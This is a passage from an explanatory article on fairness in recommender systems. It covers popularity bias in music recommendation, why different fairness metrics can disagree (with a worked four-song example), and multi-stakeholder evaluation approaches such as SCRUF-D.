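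The resulting concentration can be extreme. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports a test of a model from the streaming service Deezer on Spotify playlists, in which 15% of tracks received 80% of the recommendations. *Putting Popularity Bias Mitigation to the Test* (Ungruh, Dinnissen and colleagues, 2024) cites an analysis of another data set, in which 3% of the items had received just over 20% of the ratings but made up 60 to 100% of the recommendations, depending on the algorithm.

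Popularity bias harms some consumers as well as lesser-known artists. *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Music Recommendation* (2019) found that Last.fm listeners with less mainstream tastes got worse recommendations than mainstream listeners. *Transparency, Privacy, and Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2024) describes experiments in which all but one of the personalised algorithms intensified popularity bias for female users. Popularity bias can keep obscure artists from reaching listeners who would love them, so correcting it could help both.

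Overcorrecting for popularity could also lower the quality of recommendations. Ormosi and Savani, in a report published by the UK government, point out that some items may be popular because they are better, and that it isn't obvious how to separate this from undesirable bias.

Feedback can also make a fair choice more useful later. *Fairness in Ranking* describes a simulation by Sühr and colleagues with data on 1,462 ride-hailing drivers. Always sending the nearest driver produced the largest differences in income. A method that accounted for drivers' incomes and passengers' waits over time improved both, because drivers ended up better placed for the next request. This result may be peculiar to the data, but it could not have been found by analyzing a single moment.

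### Do listeners mind?

Feedback also affects measurements of how much accuracy a fairer system loses. In an offline test, researchers hide some of a person's past choices and check whether the system recommends them. Those choices tend to favour items that were already visible, so a system that recommends an unknown song gets no credit even if the listener would have loved it. People's ratings are also inconsistent, and Liu and Burke note that a small fall in measured accuracy may not be a real loss.

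Ungruh and colleagues gave each of 40 Spotify users three 25-song lists in random order and asked them to pick five songs from each list to add to a playlist. One list came from a standard algorithm and contained no songs from the least popular category. Another matched the mix of popular and obscure songs in the user's profile, so on average 28% of its songs were obscure. The third promoted obscure songs, which made up 81% of the list.

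Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the lists. People knew fewer of the songs on the most obscure list, which tended to lower their opinion of its quality. But unfamiliar songs gave them a stronger sense of discovering music, which raised it.

This is good evidence that a loss in offline tests need not be a loss for the listener, but 40 people are too few to rule out a modest drop in satisfaction. None of them had mainstream tastes by the study's definition, so the study left out the listeners most likely to object to obscure songs. Participants also had to look for new music. Someone who wants familiar songs in the background while cooking might react differently to a list in which 81% of the songs are obscure.

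## Why one fairness metric is not enough

A fairness metric is a formula that scores how far a system's output departs from one definition of fairness. The case for using several metrics, reconstructed here from other papers by the survey's authors, has four premises:

1. The parties to a recommendation want different things from it.
2. Each party can suffer more than one kind of harm.
3. Metrics for different harms can disagree about the same output.
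4. Which harm matters most depends on the setting.

If these hold, a good score on one metric can't show that a system treats everyone fairly.

*De-centering the (Traditional) User* (Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the first premise with an imaginary music service. Listeners want enjoyment, which the service can estimate from ratings. Songwriters want royalties and recognition, the service wants subscribers to stay, and concert venues want to sell tickets. The number of playlists that include a song may matter a great deal to its writer, but the service can't learn from it whether anyone enjoyed those playlists.

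The harms on each side also vary. A job seeker might get less suitable listings than other people do, or equally suitable ones with lower pay. Ekstrand and colleagues also count the extra effort some people need to use the system. A disabled traveller may have to set up special filters before a site recommends usable hotel rooms, while other guests get good results straight away. On the provider side, a site might show an author's book too rarely, underestimate how much readers would like it, or fail to label it as a children's book, so that parents searching for one never find it. Adding the missing label wouldn't correct the site's estimate of how much readers would like the book.

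*Dynamic Fairness-aware Recommendation Through Multi-agent Social Choice*, by Aird, Farastu and colleagues, gives the example of a news service. Fairness to places might require that readers see articles from all parts of their region over time, while fairness to viewpoints might require a range of perspectives in each day's headlines. An evaluator would have to check regional coverage over many lists and the range of perspectives in every list.

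People can also disagree about why a group deserves more exposure. Ekstrand and colleagues borrow four grounds from welfare economics: a right established outside the system, compensation for a disadvantage, reward for a contribution, and fitness, or giving a good to whoever can benefit from it most. All four could apply to the lending site Kiva. A fair-lending rule might require the site to show male and female borrowers in proportion to their numbers. Loans that are repaid slowly might need extra exposure to compensate for lenders' tendency to avoid them. Large cooperatives might earn more exposure for their effect on the local economy, and risky loans might be best recommended to lenders who tolerate risk. These grounds can favour different loans for the same place on a list.

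### One list, several verdicts

A small example shows how fairness metrics can disagree. Suppose a music service recommends four songs, the first two by artists in group A and the last two by artists in group B. The songs' relevance scores for the listener are 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4, so group A's songs account for 64% of the total relevance (1.6 of 2.5).

The simplest metric compares representation with a target. If *R*(*G*) is the share of places on the list that go to group *G*, and *T*(*G*) is the share it ought to have, the departure from fairness is

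|*R*(*G*) − *T*(*G*)|.

With a target of one half for each group, the departure is zero. But people pay more attention to the top of a list. A common way to allow for this is to give the song at rank *r* a weight of 1/log₂(*r* + 1), which makes the four weights 1, 0.63, 0.5 and 0.43. A group's exposure *E*(*G*) is the sum of its songs' weights, and equal exposure requires

*E*(A) / *E*(B) = 1.

Group A has 1.63 of the total weight of 2.56, which is 64%. The ratio is 1.75, so the list fails.

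Many people would say that better songs should get more attention. If *Y*(*G*) is the total relevance of a group's songs, exposure proportional to relevance requires

[*E*(A) / *Y*(A)] / [*E*(B) / *Y*(B)] = 1.

Group A has 64% of the exposure and 64% of the relevance. The ratio is 0.99, and the list passes.

Both exposure conditions come from Singh and Joachims. Raj and Ekstrand write them as ratios in *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics* (2020). Singh and Joachims also proposed a variant that averages the position weights of each group's songs, with more relevant songs counting for more. It multiplies each song's relevance by its position weight, adds up the results for the group, and divides by the group's total relevance.

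| Measure | Group A | Group B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of places | 50% | 50% | Equal |
| Share of exposure | 64% | 36% | A gets 1.75 times as much |
| Share of exposure ÷ share of relevance | 0.99 | 1.01 | Almost equal |
| Position-weighted relevance ÷ relevance | 0.84 | 0.47 | A gets 1.79 times as much |

Improving one fairness score can make another worse. If the service moves group A's second song to the bottom, A's share of exposure falls to 56%, the closest to an equal split that any order of these four songs allows. But A now gets less exposure than its relevance warrants, and the proportional ratio drops from 0.99 to 0.71.

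Passing the proportional test also means little if the relevance scores are wrong. Suppose the listener would enjoy group B's songs as much as group A's, but the system scored group B's too low. With the correct scores, the proportional ratio for the original list would be 1.75, the same as the equal-exposure ratio. Raj and Ekstrand note that a metric that ignores relevance can help reveal such errors, but warn that using one alone may lower the quality of the rankings.

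None of the four measures in the table shows whether some listeners are served worse than others. For that, an evaluator has to compare the groups' averages on some measure of benefit *u*:

gap = (average *u* in group X) − (average *u* in group Y).

Suppose listeners in group X get lists like the one above, while those in group Y get lists with the same pattern but half the relevance at every rank. Group A still accounts for 64% of the relevance, so every figure in the table stays the same. But the average relevance of a song is 0.63 for group X and 0.31 for group Y.

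Even on the consumer side, one fairness metric may not be enough. Ekstrand and colleagues describe metrics by Yao and Huang that count overestimates and underestimates of ratings separately. If a system predicts film ratings one star too high for every man and one star too low for every woman, the average size of the error is the same for both groups. But the system recommends films the men dislike, while the women miss films they would have enjoyed.

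### Equal to what?

The result of the representation metric depends on the target, just as the result for women authors depended on the baseline. Ekstrand and colleagues list several reasonable targets: equal shares, the mix among all providers, the mix among providers of relevant items, the mix in society at large, and the mix in the user's own history. Suppose group B makes up 30% of the service's artists, 50% of the wider population, and 80% of one fan's past listening. A list that is 50% B over-represents the group by 20 percentage points relative to the service's artists, matches the population, and under-represents the group by 30 points relative to the fan's history.

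More data won't settle which fairness target is right. The results of an image search for "CEO" could match the gender mix among heads of the largest companies, among all chief executives, or in the general population. The first two reflect who holds the job now, while the third better reflects who could hold it. A historian illustrating an article and a teacher preparing a careers lesson might reasonably want different results.

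### Do the metrics agree in practice?

Raj and Ekstrand (2022), in *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Results*, tested whether such disagreements arise with real data. They described ten metrics in a common notation and applied those they could to book recommendations from GoodReads and to two tasks from a competition in searching scholarly articles. They grouped books by whether the author was male or female, and articles by the economic development of the authors' countries. They then checked whether the metrics ranked the competing systems in the same order from fairest to least fair.

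Raj and Ekstrand found that the metrics often produced different orders, with no clear agreement overall. In the earlier version of the study, metrics that agreed in one experiment often disagreed in others. The most consistent pair also changed between versions, so treating any two metrics as interchangeable would be unwise.

The earlier version of the book test covered 5,000 readers but only four algorithms, and with so few to rank, a slight change in one score can alter the ranking. The article-ranking task had 23 systems, so it is better evidence about metrics in general, though it concerns search rather than recommendation.

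Some disagreement between metrics is to be expected, since equal exposure and exposure proportional to relevance are different goals. Ekstrand and colleagues argue that a metric's agreement with earlier results matters less than whether it measures the intended kind of fairness. Disagreement between metrics with the same goal is more worrying. Kuhlman, Gerych and Rundensteiner wrote in 2021 that it remained unclear whether even the basic metrics of equal representation measured the same thing.

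One such metric, by Zehlike and colleagues, checks the first song, then the first two, and so on, and rejects a list if a protected group appears less often than chance would plausibly explain. With group B protected and a target of one half, the four-song list passes. It opens with two A songs, which would happen by chance one time in four, and an opening run of A songs fails at the usual 5% level only when it reaches five. On the exposure metric, with the same target, group B falls 14 points short.

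A fairness score also depends on how far down the list listeners are assumed to go. If half the remaining listeners stop after each song, group A gets 80% of the exposure instead of 64%. The proportional ratio then rises from 0.99 to 2.25, although the list and the relevance scores are unchanged. Raj and Ekstrand found that almost all the metrics were sensitive to this stopping rate. An evaluator who doesn't know when listeners stop can therefore misjudge a list's fairness even with the right metric.

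Incomplete data also make some metrics unreliable. A metric that divides one group's exposure by another's grows toward infinity when the second group has almost none, and one family of metrics treated a list as perfectly fair if it had fewer than ten items whose group was known. Raj and Ekstrand prefer metrics that allow several groups and uncertain membership. They recommend one for single lists and others for sequences of lists, where the choice depends on whether relevance should count.

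### Why not add the scores together?

An operator choosing between two designs could combine several metrics into a weighted sum, but the choice of weights can change which design seems fairer. Suppose the first design has a gap of 28 points in exposure between groups of artists and a gap of 5 points in satisfaction between groups of listeners, while the second has gaps of 10 and 15 points. With equal weights, the average gap is 16.5 points for the first design and 12.5 for the second, so the second seems fairer. If listeners get three-quarters of the weight, the averages are 10.75 and 13.75, and the first seems fairer.

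When fairness metrics are combined into a weighted sum, the weights determine how much unfairness to artists is accepted to reduce unfairness to listeners. People disagree about this trade-off, and an artist may still object to the result even if the sum is calculated correctly.

But the operator still has to pick a design, and choosing without a formula also gives some harms priority over others. A stated weight at least lets people see and challenge that priority. The objection shows that a weighted sum can help with the decision, but not that it can replace the separate scores, because a low total can hide a large gap for one group. An operator could instead set a limit for each harm, though someone has to choose those limits too. For example, a limit of 10 points between groups of listeners would rule out the second design however well it treated artists.

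### Choosing the flattering number

With many metrics available, a company could also calculate them all and publish the one that makes it look best. The owner of the four-song list could truthfully announce that half its recommended songs come from each group. Requiring a single metric would prevent this, but would also hide any harm that metric doesn't measure.

A better safeguard is to state beforehand who the system should protect and from what harm. Ekstrand and colleagues want researchers to document which stakeholders' fairness they are considering. The music service's operator might state that artists in group B should get exposure in proportion to their songs' relevance, measured over a month of lists. The operator would also need to specify in advance where the relevance scores come from and how users are assumed to read the lists, since changing either can reverse the result.

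This limits a company's ability to choose a metric after seeing the results, but the company could still start by choosing a harm it knows it doesn't cause. Outsiders would need to be able to question that choice. Regulators do this in some fields, and in others artists or job seekers could do it through interviews. But Burke and colleagues note that researchers generally haven't consulted stakeholders in developing the metrics in the fairness literature, and that practitioners in industry usually have little freedom to do so, even when they think it would help.

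### Several definitions in one system

If several kinds of fairness matter at once, a recommender needs a way to act on them together. Aird and colleagues propose SCRUF-D (Social Choice for Recommendation Under Fairness – Dynamic), which extends the framework Sonboli helped develop in 2020 and re-ranks an ordinary recommender's output in two stages.

A separate software agent represents each fairness concern. On Kiva, one agent might promote health loans and another loans to Africa. Each agent computes a score from 0 to 1 for how fair recent recommendations have been by its own definition, a score for how well its concern suits the current user, and a preference score for each loan. The system first uses the fairness and suitability scores to choose which agents will influence the user's list (allocation). It then combines those agents' preference scores with the recommender's predictions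 (aggregation).

A simplified version of the researchers' own example shows the effect. The recommender predicts a member's interest in six loans as 0.6, 0.5, 0.3, 0.3, 0 and 0. Health loans have had too little exposure, and a weighted lottery picks the health agent. That agent gives 1 to each health loan and 0 to the rest. The final score is

0.75 × predicted interest + 0.25 × agent's score.

A health loan with a predicted interest of 0.3 now scores 0.475 and moves from joint third place to first, ahead of the favourite, which scores 0.45.

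That list includes no African loans, so when a similar member arrives, the lottery favours the Africa agent. An African loan with a predicted interest of zero scores 0.25 and ranks third, ahead of two loans at 0.225. By the time a third member arrives, every agent's fairness score is back to 1, and that member gets the original recommendations.

The system therefore intervenes only when a concern has fallen behind, and each concern has its own definition and record. But it still relies on weights. Giving the agent 25% is a judgement about how much fairness should count against predicted interest, and using the lottery means assuming that a score of 0.5 for health is comparable to 0.5 for Africa. The researchers call this a fairly strong assumption, though weaker than treating fairness as comparable to revenue. They also acknowledge that the software would promote a harmful goal as readily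 as a good one. Its results depend on whom the organisation consulted when it designed the agents.

The rule for combining preferences also affects the balance between fairness and accuracy. *Social Choice for Heterogeneous Fairness*, by Aird, Štefancová and colleagues (2024), explored different rules on several data sets. Besides weighted sums, a designer can use voting rules such as Borda, which awards points by position, or Copeland, which compares items in pairs and counts their wins. According to *Aggregating User Preferences while Ensuring Equity, Diversity, and Inclusion using Graph Summarization* (2026), both SCRUF-D papers found that fairness and accuracy were in tension and that different rules balanced them differently. The 2026 paper left SCRUF-D out of its experiments because the method would have needed separate design and calibration for each of four data sets. That work would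 be a real burden for a company with many products, although some of it is deciding what fairness means in each one.

### Evaluating for everyone affected

In 2025, Burke and colleagues proposed starting with that decision. Evaluators identify the people and organisations a system affects, work out what each of them values, and turn those values into specific goals. Only then do they choose measures, and they may combine the results at the end. On the music service, for example, a songwriter might value recognition. Building an audience would be a goal that follows from that value, and exposure would be one way to measure progress.

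The proposal covers more parties than consumers, providers and the platform. Upstream stakeholders, such as songwriters, contribute to an item without directly supplying it. Downstream stakeholders are affected by a consumer's choice, as children are when their teacher picks a recommended book. A metric based only on the teacher's response could give a high score to books that bore the children. Third parties include government agencies that enforce anti-discrimination law.

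Burke and colleagues separate evaluation from optimisation. A company can audit how its recommender affects songwriters without programming it to maximise their royalties. This makes it easier to use several metrics, because the company can learn about a harm before deciding how much weight to give it. The company can use the usual consumer-only evaluation as a baseline to see what a wider evaluation adds.

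The main obstacle is still the shortage of data that Burke warned of in 2017. For example, an evaluator may have no record of how revenue is split among providers. Platforms are also reluctant to discuss whose interests their recommendations serve. Burke and colleagues point to a rare exception at the bottom of a Spotify help page, where the company says commercial considerations may influence recommendations in some cases.

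If publishing the metrics shows providers exactly how a platform measures relevance or exposure, some will misdescribe their items to improve their scores, much as website owners have long tried to trick search engines. Burke and colleagues consider it an open question how a platform can give providers useful results without helping them game the metrics. A musician may therefore have to rely on a platform's own account of whether it is fair, or on an outside auditor who can see the details in confidence.
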